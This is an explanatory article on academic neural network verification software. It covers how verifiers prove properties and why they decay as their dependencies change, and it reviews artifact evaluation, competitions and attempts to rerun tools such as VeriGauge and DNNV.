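# Maintenance, abandonment and reproducibility of academic neural network verification software

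## What a neural network verifier does and what it needs to run

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained neural network has a certain property for every input in a given range. For example, it may try to prove that no small change to the pixels of a photograph alters the label an image classifier gives it. In ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, small networks advise an aircraft on avoiding collisions, and one property to prove is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Testing cannot prove either property because there are far too many inputs to try.

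More than a dozen verifiers exist. Since 2020 their developers have entered them in a yearly contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Most began as research software at universities, and many stop working within a few years of the paper that introduced them, mainly because of the other software they depend on.

### The problem and the verdicts

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the problem in a form that most of the field shares. Take a network f, a set X of inputs and a property P of outputs. The claim to prove is:

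for every x in X, P(f(x)) holds.

For the photograph, X contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most some small amount, and P(f(x)) holds when the correct label receives the highest score.

Verifiers usually work on the negation of the property, checking whether X contains an x for which P(f(x)) fails. The names of the verdicts follow from this, on the model of solvers for logical satisfiability, as Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) explain in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*. If such an x exists, the negated problem is satisfiable, so the verdict is *sat* and the verifier returns the x as a counterexample. If no such x exists, the verdict is *unsat* and the property holds. A verifier may also return *unknown*, when its method ends without a conclusion, or *timeout*, when it runs out of time.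 A crash is not a verdict, but it earns zero points, the same as an unknown, under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

A simple search for bad inputs can establish sat but not unsat, because failing to find a counterexample does not show that none exists.

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if it decides every problem it supports, given enough time. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) also requires a sound verifier to return only genuine counterexamples, while Liu and colleagues include that requirement in completeness. The narrower definition of soundness is more useful for software that may have faults, because it separates false proofs from false counterexamples, which are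 easier to detect. Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof provides no input to test.

Soundness and completeness describe a verifier's algorithm, and its implementation may fall short of them. *SoundnessBench* (2024), which presents a set of test problems for verifiers, notes that bugs can make an implementation unsound even when the design is rigorous. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) lists among the main drawbacks of complete methods that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids running times that can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Timeouts are therefore normal for a complete verifier and do not indicate a defect.

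### A worked example

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has two hidden neurons and an output that adds their values. ReLU turns a negative number into 0 and leaves any other number unchanged. The question is whether f(x) is at most 1.5 for every x in [−1, 1].

The function is the absolute value of x, so it is easy to check by hand that its maximum is 1 and the property holds. A network with millions of parameters has no such shortcut, so a verifier works through the layers. Bound propagation computes lower and upper limits on each neuron from the limits on the input. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes its simplest form, interval arithmetic, as needing only a rule for each type of layer. In this example, the first neuron receives x and the second receives −x. Both inputs lie in [−1, 1], so both outputs lie in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2].

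That result is not a proof, because the upper limit of 2 exceeds 1.5, and it is not a refutation, because the lower limit of 0 is below 1.5. A verifier that stopped here would return unknown. In fact, f(x) cannot reach 2, since x would have to equal 1 and −1 at once. The upper limit is too high because interval arithmetic bounds the two neurons separately, without accounting for the fact that both depend on the same x.

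Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem into pieces, here by cutting the input range at 0. On [0, 1] the second neuron is always 0 and the first lies in [0, 1], so the sum is at most 1. On [−1, 0] the neurons swap roles and the sum is again at most 1. The property holds on both halves, which cover the whole range, so the verdict is unsat. In general, the verifier keeps a list of unsettled pieces. It computes bounds for one piece at a time, deletes the piece if the bounds prove the property there, and otherwise cuts it in two. If the list becomes empty, the verdict is unsat. If the bounds show that a piece violates the property throughout, the verdict is sat.

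The position of a cut affects whether the verifier needs more cuts. A cut at 0.6 would leave the piece [−1, 0.6], whose upper limit is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, and the verifier would have to cut again. Choosing cuts well is a large part of designing a modern verifier, and two tools that use the same mathematics can differ greatly in speed because they choose cuts differently.

If the limit is lowered from 1.5 to 0.9, the property becomes false. Repeatedly halving the input range towards 1 eventually produces the piece [0.9375, 1], where the lower bound on the output is 0.9375. This is above 0.9, so every point in the piece is a counterexample. Many verifiers would find a counterexample before halving the range, because they first test a batch of inputs, and x = 1 already violates the property.

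Boetius and colleagues note that halving the input range and bounding with intervals already gives a complete method, but it does not scale to images. A picture from the CIFAR-100 dataset has 3,072 input values, and halving each range once would produce 2 to the power 3,072 pieces. Leading verifiers therefore often cut on a hidden neuron, treating it as "on" in one case and "off" in the other. In the example, "first neuron on" means x ≥ 0. But a method that bounds each neuron independently may still let x range over [−1, 1] when it reaches the second neuron, so the bound on the total stays at 2. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this weakness and credits β-CROWN with fixing it by feeding the condition x ≥ 0 back into the bounds. Tighter bounds also reduce the need to cut. Using linear bounds in place of intervals gives 1 for this function without any cuts.

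### ONNX and VNN-LIB

A verifier has to read both the network and the property to check. ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange, is a file format that stores a trained network as a graph of standard operations. VNN-LIB is a text format for properties. VNN-COMP adopted both in 2021. For the worked example, the ONNX file would hold the two neurons and the sum. The VNN-LIB file would describe a counterexample as an input X between −1 and 1, inclusive, with an output Y greater than 1.5.

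Neither format is completely fixed. *DNNV* (2021), a framework that translates one network and property for many verifiers, was built because each verifier accepted only its own subset of ONNX operations. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a verifier checks the ONNX translation of a network, which may differ from the network its developers trained, and that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. The ONNX documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence.

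Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), developers wrote mutually incompatible variants of it. It also allowed only one network per question. Anyone who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them into one file first, so the verifier checked a file that differed from both of the files in use.

Version 2.0 supplies a grammar, a precise meaning for each query and a line that states the version. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced it in December 2025 with ready-made parsers, and described the upgrade as three steps: add the parser, change the code that walks through the property, and support a new command line. Daggitt also planned to have a team of students upgrade existing verifiers, which suggests that he did not expect every author to do it. By the 2026 competition, most entrants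 could read most files in the new version and used 1.0 for the rest. Agate, a newcomer, could not yet read a strict "greater than", which the worked example needs.

The ONNX version also matters, but a VNN-LIB query does not record it. Roy and colleagues have verifiers read it from the network file, and they urge researchers to report both version numbers with any result, which published work sometimes fails to do.

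### The layers underneath

The table lists the layers from bottom to top. Its 2026 examples come from the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected from entrants. CUDA is Nvidia's software for general computation on graphics processors.

| Layer | What a verifier uses it for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver and CUDA | Bounding many pieces at the same time | Ten of the thirteen tools in 2026 ran on GPU machines |
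| Programming language | Running everything above | Python for most; MATLAB for CORA and NNV |
| Tensor library | Matrix arithmetic | PyTorch for α,β-CROWN and n2v; JAX for Agate and Bright |
| ONNX and its runtime | Loading the network; running it to check a counterexample | ONNX Runtime |
| LP or MILP solver | Tighter bounds, or exact answers on small networks | Gurobi for NeuralSAT; GLPK for nnenum; HiGHS for n2v |
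| Property parser | Reading VNN-LIB | Each tool's own parser, or the shared ones of 2025 |
| The tool's own code | Choosing cuts, managing the list of pieces | |

Not every verifier has every layer. Marabou has its own engine for linear problems and an interface to outside solvers (Wu et al., 2024). Other setups have more layers. For example, MathWorks documents how to set the options of α,β-CROWN, a Python program, from inside MATLAB. Its ACAS Xu example multiplies the network's output by −1, so the user has to change one option from "max" to "min" to check the intended property.

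Each layer works only with certain versions of the layers next to it, so one change can require several others. The family of code that led to α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, shows how quickly requirements change. The README of the 2018 CROWN code, archived by Ecosyste.ms, lists TensorFlow 1.8 and 1.10. The README of *β-CROWN*, from 2021, lists Python 3.7 or later and PyTorch 1.8. Verified Intelligence's *Installation* page for auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library inside α,β-CROWN, now requires Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0 or later, so no single environment satisfies all three.

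Replacing a laboratory's graphics card can make a verifier stop with an error, even if its code hasn't changed. The new card may need a newer version of CUDA than a 2021 release of PyTorch supports. A newer PyTorch may need a newer Python, and it may lack functions that the verifier calls.

A new version of a layer can also shift results slightly without causing a visible error. For 2026 the competition's organisers checked every counterexample with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12 because, as Ladner and colleagues explain, a counterexample very close to the limit can pass or fail depending on the numerical details of how the network runs. If the worked example had asked whether f(x) is at most 1, the true maximum would equal the limit, and a rounding error of one ten-millionth would make x = 1 look like a violation. Fixing the versions makes the result of such a check repeatable,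 but does not ensure that it is correct.

### Five conditions that people confuse

"The code is available" can mean several things, and a verifier may meet one condition and fail the next.

A verifier is *downloadable* if anyone can fetch the program. PyRAT's developers at CEA-List, a French public research institute, keep the source closed and license the tool to academics for free. Agate's author offers the full source on request.

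It is *installable* if every dependency is still obtainable and the set-up finishes on a current machine. In 2021 the VNN-COMP organisers installed each entry with scripts its authors had just written, but Brix and colleagues report that in many cases the two sides had to debug the installation together. An outsider five years later has the same scripts but no one to ask for help.

A verifier *runs* if it returns a verdict on an actual problem, which installation does not guarantee. The solver database of the VNN-LIB project installs each registered verifier once, queries it for the features it supports, stores the reply and deletes the program. An entry there is therefore good evidence that a verifier installs and responds, but only weak evidence that it can verify anything.

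A tool *reproduces the published numbers* if people other than its authors obtain the same verdicts in comparable time on comparable hardware. A tool that runs well can still fail to meet this standard, often because its results depended on settings chosen for particular problems. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, tested verifiers on 79 networks from a practitioner's point of view because competition entrants carefully adapt their tools to the benchmarks.

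A verifier is *maintained* if someone still repairs it and keeps it working on current systems. Maintenance can conflict with reproduction, because improving the search changes the results. α,β-CROWN has separate copies for this reason. The β-CROWN repository now contains only the commands that regenerate the 2021 paper's results, and a copy for the 2026 competition has a notice directing everyone else to the main version. Such a copy may reproduce its results for years in a preserved environment without maintenance.

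### Who writes these programs

Universities produced eleven of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, CEA-List produced one, and an unaffiliated author wrote the other. The α,β-CROWN team lists a student lead and a faculty advisor, which is typical. A doctoral student writes most of the code, and a professor provides the funding and continuity. The student's post ends with the thesis. Researchers can publish a new method, but not a repair that makes an old tool work with a new version of PyTorch, and graduates who move to a company or another university seldom have paid time for such repairs. Some groups pass a tool on to the next student, but others have nobody to take it over. For example, Agate, SobolBox and SuperSimple, all entrants in 2026, each list only one team member.

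## Artifact evaluation when a verifier is published

Some conferences that publish verifiers hold an artifact evaluation, in which a second committee installs and runs the software behind a paper. The artifact is the package of code, data and instructions that the authors submit. The student who wrote the program is usually still around to answer questions at this stage, so it is an easy time to find out whether someone outside the project can use the verifier.

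The three most relevant venues are CAV (Computer Aided Verification), TACAS (Tools and Algorithms for the Construction and Analysis of Systems) and SAIV (Symposium on AI Verification). CAV and TACAS publish software that proves properties of programs and hardware, and both also accept work on neural networks. For example, NNV appeared at CAV in 2020 and 2023. SAIV specializes in AI verification and hosts VNN-COMP.

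### Which papers need an artifact

The 2025 version of CAV's *Artifact Evaluation* required a tool paper's artifact to reach at least the "Functional" level, explained below, for the paper to be accepted. The 2026 version doesn't require an artifact for any category of paper, and the evaluation result doesn't affect acceptance.

TACAS still requires an artifact for full tool papers and short tool demonstrations. ETAPS's *TACAS 2026*, the call from the federation of European conferences that includes TACAS, expects both to earn the Functional and Available badges, and the paper's reviewers consider the outcome. ETAPS's *TACAS 2027* keeps evaluation mandatory for both kinds of paper, with a deadline of 29 October 2026. ATVA, a smaller verification conference, rejected tool papers in 2025 if their artifacts did not earn the Functional badge. Research papers are exempt at all of these venues,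 but a new verifier often first appears in a research paper about its method.

SAIV asks for much less. Its call for papers, *2nd CfP* (2026), strongly encourages authors who report experiments to make their data available but does not mention artifact evaluation. SAIV (2025) used the same wording. VNN-COMP entrants can publish descriptions of their tools in SAIV's proceedings, and for those tools the competition's automated installation comes closest to an outside check. None of these rules cover a verifier whose paper appears at a machine-learning conference.

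### From submission to decision

If CAV accepted a verifier paper on 17 April 2026, its authors had ten days to submit the artifact. They sent CAV a link to one zip file and its SHA-256 checksum, which changes if anyone alters the file. The zip file had to contain a licence that lets reviewers run the program, a README with instructions, and the software in a form that works on someone else's machine. Usually that means a Docker image, which bundles a program with the libraries it needs, or a virtual machine image, which holds a complete simulated computer. Authors could also send only their own package, with installers for everything it depends on, to run on a standard virtual machine. CAV recommends this last option because other researchers find it easier to build on than a sealed image with one script inside.

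TACAS supplies a standard virtual machine for artifact evaluation. The 2026 version is available on Zenodo, a public research archive, and takes about 7 GB for each of two processor types. It contains Ubuntu 25.04, Python, and compilers or runtimes for several other languages. The list of contents does not include PyTorch, ONNX Runtime or LP solvers, so a neural network verifier's artifact has to include whichever of these it needs. Since 2025, TACAS has accepted a Docker image as an alternative to using the virtual machine.

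At least two committee members review each artifact at CAV, in two passes. The first is a "smoke test", in which reviewers download the package, set it up and run a short trial without checking any claim in the paper. They report any failure, such as an image that does not start or a script that crashes. In 2026 the smoke test ran from 28 April to 3 May, and authors had from 4 to 8 May to send a repaired version. From 9 to 24 May, reviewers compared the software's output with the paper's claims and chose the badges. At TACAS, ETAPS allows authors to answer one set of questions, but they cannot replace their files.

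The main review lasts sixteen days, but reviewers can't work on it full-time. The TACAS 2026 committee has more than eighty members, most of them at universities with their own research to do. Both conferences therefore want authors with long experiments to offer a representative subset that finishes in about eight hours on a laptop. This can be a small fraction of the full evaluation. The *Reproduction Package for TACAS 2026 Article 'A Case Study in Firmware Verification'* (2026) lists 1,751 hours of processor time for the full evaluation and two processor cores as the minimum hardware. Two cores running continuously would need about 36 days, which is longer than the 35 days between submission and notification for voluntary artifacts at TACAS that year.

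The same difficulty arises with neural network verifiers. With a limit of five minutes per problem, eight hours is enough for 96 problems that run to the limit. A subset chosen to fit that time will probably favour problems that finish quickly, but the differences between two good verifiers tend to appear on slow ones.

### The badges

CAV and TACAS both take their badges from an Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) scheme. The definitions below follow ETAPS. A DOI is a permanent identifier for a published object.

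| Badge | What earns it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Available | A public archive holds the artifact permanently under a DOI | Whether the software works |
| Functional | The artifact is documented, consistent with the paper and as complete as is reasonable, and it runs | Whether it will run later, or on other problems |
| Reusable | The artifact is well above Functional, with documentation and structure that help others adapt it | Whether anyone will repair it |
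| Results Reproduced | Other people obtain the main results in a later study, using the authors' artifacts | Whether a separate implementation would agree |
| Results Replicated | Other people obtain the main results without the authors' artifacts | |

Neither CAV nor TACAS offers the Results Reproduced badge, which corresponds to the usual meaning of "reproducible". ETAPS advises its committees to be careful with that badge because the "subsequent study" it calls for may be more than a time-limited review can do. The Functional badge at TACAS comes close, since ETAPS explains it as reproducing all or almost all key results, but reviewers run only the subset they have time for.

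An artifact can have the Available badge even if it doesn't work and, in principle, even if it partly contradicts the paper. CAV requires a licence that lets people run the artifact outside the evaluation, but the licence need not let them modify it or run it on other benchmarks. Someone could therefore download a verifier with the badge and have no right to try it on their own neural network.

A badge does not establish that a verifier's answers are right. In 2025, CAV asked authors to document how they had tested correctness, for example by comparing outputs with those of other tools, and made this one of four questions for the Functional badge. Reviewers could check that such testing existed, but two people cannot repeat much of it in two weeks. Artifact reviewers do not check the mathematics either. SPLASH's *Call for Artifacts*, for the programming-languages conference OOPSLA, excludes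 paper proofs because the committee lacks the time and expertise to review them carefully. If a bug made a verifier report a false property as proved, rerunning it on the reviewer's laptop would produce the same wrong verdict, which would count as agreement with the paper.

### Graphics cards and licensed software

The rules treat some normal requirements of neural network verifiers as exceptional. CAV lists GPUs as "non-standard hardware", along with quantum computers, but most of the tools in VNN-COMP 2026 ran on GPU machines. CORA and NNV need MATLAB, which cannot be shipped inside an image.

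CAV suggests replacing a commercial program with a free equivalent, such as GNU Octave for MATLAB, and leaving a switch for reviewers who own a licence. It adds that if the replacement changes the results so much that they no longer match the trends in the paper, the artifact cannot have the Functional badge. For a verifier built around a GPU, the obvious replacement is a CPU. The verifier would then bound fewer subproblems before the time limit and time out on more problems. This might change its ranking against other tools, and the artifact could then be denied the badge.

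Tool paper authors at TACAS can ask to be exempted from running their artifact on the standard machine, from earning one of the two expected badges, or from submitting an artifact at all. ETAPS lists GPUs, computing clusters and licensing problems as possible grounds. A missing badge is therefore weak evidence against a neural network verifier, since the reviewers may only have lacked a suitable graphics card.

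### What an archive keeps, and the case of DNNV

DNNV's developers presented it at CAV in 2021 and deposited its artifact on Zenodo. A framework like DNNV, which relies on other verifiers for its verdicts, is hard to archive.

Because of the deposit, a reader of the 2021 paper can still find the matching code, whatever its developers do to the live repository. TACAS advises authors to provide a DOI for the exact version behind the paper, an archive that will last, files that nobody can change afterwards, and a licence. A repository on a code-hosting site does not meet the requirement for a lasting archive, because the company can close the service, as happened with Google Code.

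A framework's code is a small part of the software that produced its results. Reproducing them also requires the verifiers that the framework calls, each with its own Python, tensor library and solver. Installing these inside the image keeps them at their 2021 versions. If the authors supply download scripts instead, every server the scripts contact must still be running and offering the same files years later. TACAS designed its virtual machine for self-contained artifacts, so that they would still work after several years, when web pages had gone. Since 2025, however, it has permitted "reasonable network access" during installation, and it asks authors to fix the version of anything they download. Fixing the version prevents unwanted updates, but the installation can still fail if the file is removed.

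Even a complete image doesn't include everything needed to run a verifier. The user needs Docker or a virtual machine program and a processor of the right type, so CAV requires authors to state whether they built for Intel or Apple chips. A verifier that uses a GPU needs a compatible card and driver on the user's machine. Any commercial solver used by DNNV's verifiers needs a current licence.

### The ARCH-COMP repeatability evaluations

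ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, such as vehicles and the software that steers them. One category covers systems controlled by a neural network, so a tool has to analyze the network and the physical system together over time. The competition has had its own repeatability evaluation since 2017.

*ARCH-COMP23 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Johnson, 2023) describes how the competition evaluates repeatability. Each team uploads a zip file with a Dockerfile (a recipe for building a Docker image), its code and licence files, and a script. A server builds the image, runs the benchmarks and returns the results or the error message. Every tool ran on the same 64-core machine. Johnson judged all eleven entries in 2023 repeatable, including the three in the neural network category (CORA, JuliaReach and NNV).

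That perfect score covers eleven entries from only six programs, since CORA and JuliaReach each entered three categories and Verse entered two. Authors could correct a failed submission and try again until it worked, so a tool that never worked would be missing from the results rather than recorded as a failure. Three of the seven categories had no entries in the evaluation. Johnson attributes this to confusion about the new system and says that the missing tools should not count as irreproducible.

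The evaluators also had ties to the tools. Johnson, a co-author of NNV, did most of the evaluation himself, without a committee. The automatic system came from Matthias Althoff's group, which develops CORA. Johnson calls the evaluation independent, and a server that runs every entry in the same way leaves little room for favouritism. Still, an evaluation by people outside this small group of researchers would be a stronger test.

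The 2025 edition kept the same design, according to *ARCH25*, EasyChair's collection of abstracts from the workshop. Five tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV) ran on twelve benchmarks in the neural network category, and all but immrax had taken part before. The organisers reused the previous year's hardware and benchmarks, so they could compare the two years. They found similar results, with slightly shorter running times for CORA and NNV on some benchmarks. Immrax's results differed from the others' on two benchmarks, which the organisers attribute to its different way of abstracting the problem. This comparison across years is useful because a badge never provides one, but the tools it covers still had active developers.

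The competition organisers copy submissions and results to a Git repository for long-term archiving. A CAV artifact preserves the finished environment as a Docker image, whereas the competition's archive preserves Dockerfiles, whose dependencies must be downloaded again for each build. Anyone who tries to run the 2023 entries in 2033 will therefore depend on servers that nobody in the competition controls.

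### Do evaluated artifacts last longer?

There is still a good case for badges. Johnson observes that computational results can become irreproducible over time, sometimes even for the researchers who produced them, and that authors have little formal incentive to prevent this. Evaluation gives them an incentive and a deadline, and makes them write down steps they would otherwise keep in their heads. CAV tells authors to have a second person try the package from scratch before submission, which should by itself catch many faults. When a smoke test fails, authors repair the fault within days, while the code is fresh in their minds.

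It is harder to establish whether artifact evaluation makes the software last longer. The procedure ends when the committee announces its badges, and neither CAV nor TACAS provides for a second run in later years. A fair test would try to run artifacts of the same age, with and without badges, on a current machine. It would also have to account for selection, since authors who volunteer an artifact are probably more careful, and their software might have lasted anyway. CAV's change of rules could partly avoid this problem. All of its 2025 tool papers had to pass artifact evaluation, while those of 2026 did not have to, so rerunning both groups around 2030 could show what effect the requirement had.

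### How software verification archives its tools

The annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), for tools that verify ordinary programs, aims among other things to conserve tools for later reuse and to teach doctoral students how to package them. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes a central repository that holds an entry for each tool in a standard format, with the DOIs of its archived versions, its default options, a contact and its record in competitions. Someone who wants to run a tool from an earlier year can look up which file to download and which settings to use.

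SV-COMP 2026 evaluated 61 verifiers for C programs and 11 for Java, of which only 43 had the active support of a team. The organisers ran the others without that support, on a set of tasks that had grown since the year before. The organisers expect a verifier to supply a witness, a file of evidence that another program can check. When they retired an old format for one kind of witness, they still accepted it from verifiers without a team, because nobody was left to update those tools.

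Neural network verification has no verifier archive on the scale of SV-COMP's. The solver database of the VNN-LIB project keeps no copy of the verifiers it installs. The SV-COMP approach would also be harder to apply to neural network verifiers. A verifier for C programs typically needs only an ordinary processor, so an archive with the program and its libraries is nearly complete. Archives of neural network verifiers would often lack the GPU driver and the solver licence, which the organisers would have to supply every year.

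## Attempts to rerun verifiers after publication

Artifact reviewers run a verifier soon after its developers finish it. Outsiders who try later, on newer machines and without the developers' help, rarely publish what happened. The most detailed account is *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* (2024), in which Moulton, McCully and Hastings of Dakota State University describe trying to rerun VeriGauge, a toolkit that applies many verification methods to the same networks. Linyi Li, Tao Xie and Bo Li built VeriGauge for a survey, *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, and published its results on a website. The survey appeared at a security conference in 2023, a year before the attempted rerun, but the software VeriGauge needs is several years older.

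### The VeriGauge rerun

The team began with a powerful computer that had 64 GB of memory and a 24 GB Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. The computer ran Windows 11, so they installed Ubuntu 22.04 under WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows, along with the latest CUDA toolkit.

Missing packages caused the first failure. The install script for ERAN, one of the verifiers in VeriGauge, required specific versions of the tool m4, the arithmetic libraries GMP and MPFR, and the solver Gurobi 9.1. These were hard to obtain or incompatible with current software repositories, so the team had to find them by hand.

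VeriGauge's list of Python packages had similar gaps. One package, cdd, contained a Python 2 print statement, which Python 3 rejects, so the installation failed. The team downloaded the package, corrected the line and installed their own copy.

TensorFlow was harder to fix because VeriGauge's code calls TensorFlow's contrib module throughout, and current versions no longer have it. The 1.x versions do, but they do not install on Python 3.8 or newer. Converting the code to TensorFlow 2 would have been largely manual work, so the team installed Python 3.7 alongside the system's own Python and kept it in a separate environment. That environment had 23 packages at fixed versions, including PyTorch 1.4.0 and TensorFlow 1.15.4, and in the team's words it "more or less worked".

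VeriGauge still couldn't use the graphics card. According to Nvidia's website, the driver and CUDA toolkit were too new for the code. The team installed an older toolkit but kept the driver, because Windows depended on it too. They then learned that Li and colleagues had used a much older card, a GTX 1080, for all their tests on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They found a computer with that card and set it up again with Windows 11, Ubuntu 20.04 and CUDA 11.6.

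On this machine the software started but ran out of memory. The command from VeriGauge's documentation ran seven methods in a single run, and Linux soon killed the process. Raising Linux's share of memory from 8 GB to the machine's full 16 GB did not help. The team then set aside 64 GB of disk as extra memory, and the run got further but failed when it tried to reserve 18.5 GB on a graphics card with 8 GB. The RTX 4090 had enough memory, but the old code could not use it.

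The command may also have started a larger job than the original authors ran on that card. It did not specify a dataset, while the command that eventually worked was limited to MNIST. If the 18.5 GB request came from a network for larger images, reading the documentation more closely might have prevented it.

### How the numbers compared

Sixteen tests ran with some success, but many others stopped with errors. The team never found a test that produced the survey's figures for "empirical robust accuracy", the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack.

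They compared numbers for one test only, the first that had worked. It applied a method called kReLU to a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on MNIST. The result was five log files, which Moulton and colleagues set against the figures on the survey's website:

| Log file | Website | Rerun | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 95.05% | 95.00% | 0.05 |
| adv1 | 98.00% | 98.00% | 0.00 |
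| cadv1 | 96.89% | 96.00% | 0.89 |
| adv3 | 83.27% | 78.00% | 5.27 |
| cadv3 | 35.87% | 28.00% | 7.87 |

They call some of these differences "quite profound" and give the largest as 21.94%, which is the 7.87-point gap divided by the original figure. The table doesn't support that description. Each log had 200 lines, one per image, whereas the website's figures probably cover all 10,000 images in the MNIST test set. With a random sample of 200, the standard error would be about 2.6 points for adv3 and 3.4 points for cadv3. The two gaps are about 2.0 and 2.3 times as large, which is unusual but could happen by chance. All five rerun figures are also whole percentages, which suggests that each log covered only 100 different images. In that case the gaps are only 1.4 and 1.6 standard errors, which sampling alone could easily explain.

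The table also probably does not test a verifier. The website's figures come from a section on clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly, which can be measured without a verifier. Moulton and colleagues take the labels to mean increasing levels of attack, but if all five rows are clean accuracies, the labels more plausibly stand for five networks trained in different ways. Their explanation of adv1 in the first version of the paper mentions "weights" and a "dictionary you provided". This looks like an answer to somebody's question, so their account of the log files needs some caution. If the table does report clean accuracy, the rerun showed that the networks still load and classify about as well as before, but it did not check kReLU's proofs.

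The study is also limited to one team's attempt to use one toolkit, and the team's members came to verification from cybersecurity. They write that an incomplete verifier cannot guarantee the absence of adversarial examples even when it reports a network as robust, which is wrong if the verifier is sound. A specialist would probably have got further. The team could also have tried an older driver without affecting Windows if it had used a computer that ran only Linux.

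The installation failures are much stronger evidence than the accuracy table, because anyone who installs VeriGauge from its original instructions will run into the same print call and Python version limit, whatever their expertise.

### Eight verifiers on an old cluster

Researchers at Leiden University had far more success. König and colleagues ran eight complete verifiers in their study of 79 networks. They had considered twelve, according to König's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, which includes the study as a chapter. To qualify, a verifier had to have finished in the top five of VNN-COMP in 2021 or 2022, or be supported by DNNV.

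The study left out four of the twelve verifiers. It included newer replacements for Reluplex, Planet and ERAN (Marabou, BaB and MN-BaB, respectively). The fourth, MIPVerify, could not check local robustness through DNNV, and this was the only property the study examined. Local robustness means that small changes to an image don't change its label.

None of the four exclusions was for a failed installation, but this is weak evidence of how many published verifiers still run. The list included only verifiers that had entered the competition or that DNNV supported, which left out most of the tools likely to fail. Competition entrants had recently installed their programs on the organisers' machines, and DNNV's developers had already installed the tools they supported.

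The group ran five verifiers, BaB, Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet, on CPUs through DNNV 0.4.8. The other three, BaDNB, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, need a GPU and had no DNNV support, so the group used each one's own code and recorded the exact version. Every problem had a one-hour time limit, and the CPU verifiers were also limited to one core and 3 GB of memory per problem. The study took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

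The cluster that König and colleagues used probably helped them run the tools. It ran CentOS Linux 7, released in 2014, and had GTX 1080 Ti cards with 11 GB of memory, from the same generation as the card that Moulton and colleagues had to track down. Old research software is much easier to run on a cluster that nobody has upgraded, so König's results don't show that the same tools would install on a new machine.

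König kept the default settings because the study took a practitioner's point of view. α,β-CROWN had won VNN-COMP in 2021 and 2022, and the framework that contains BaDNB had come third in 2021. But on 2,500 problems from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, BaDNB solved 2,332 and α,β-CROWN solved 1,828. On 2,500 MNIST problems, α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 and BaDNB solved 1,188. These figures cover only networks with ReLU neurons. They don't contradict the competition results, which came from other problems and tuned settings, but they show that a competition result is a poor guide to what a new user will get.

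Neurify solved only 871 of the 2,500 MNIST problems, mostly because many of the networks take images with three dimensions and Neurify accepts only two or four. It was often faster than the other tools on the problems whose input it accepted. König also notes that DNNV included an older version of VeriNet than the one VeriNet's developers offered, which could have made VeriNet look weaker than it was.

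### DNNV, and what it depends on

DNNV provides a common interface to nine verifiers: Reluplex, Planet, MIPVerify, Neurify, ERAN, BaB, Marabou, nnenum and VeriNet. A single command installs any of them. DNNV then translates the problem into the chosen verifier's input format, runs the verifier and returns its verdict. If the verifier produces a counterexample, DNNV runs the network on it to check that it is real. DNNV removes much of the work that VeriGauge's users had to do by hand, because its developers have already chosen which version of each verifier to install and worked out how to call it.

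However, someone must also maintain the framework. The README of *DNNV* specifies Python 3.7, 3.8 or 3.9. Official support for Python 3.9 ended in October 2025, so none of these versions still gets security fixes. DNNV also requires NumPy below 1.22, ONNX below 1.11 and TensorFlow below 2.8. Its bundled copy of VeriNet requires PyTorch 1.4.0, the same release that VeriGauge needed.

The latest release of DNNV, 0.6.0, dates from August 2022. In a count of 321 commits (recorded changes to the code), its lead developer, David Shriver, had made 304, under three email addresses. Development has nearly stopped. A later record shows one new issue and no proposed code changes over a year.

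DNNV also offers a Docker image that includes every verifier except those that need Gurobi. The image saves users from having to find an old version of Python and is probably the easiest way to run DNNV today. But DNNV is still out of date, because its nine verifiers don't include any of the GPU verifiers that König had to run separately.

### Auto-Verify

The Leiden group built a newer framework to fill that gap. In *Auto-Verify*, a master's thesis that König co-supervised, Spek (2023) notes that DNNV offered no GPU tools, gave no access to a verifier's settings and received few updates. Auto-Verify installs four verifiers (α,β-CROWN, nnenum, VeriNet and OVAL-BaB), each in its own environment so that their requirements cannot conflict. It can also run several at once on the same problem and stop when one finds an answer.

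To guard against decay, Spek set up an automatic test that ran on each change to an important branch of the code. The test created a fresh Docker container and installed Auto-Verify and all four verifiers in it. Auto-Verify also has a separate result for crashes, because Spek found them common enough to need one.

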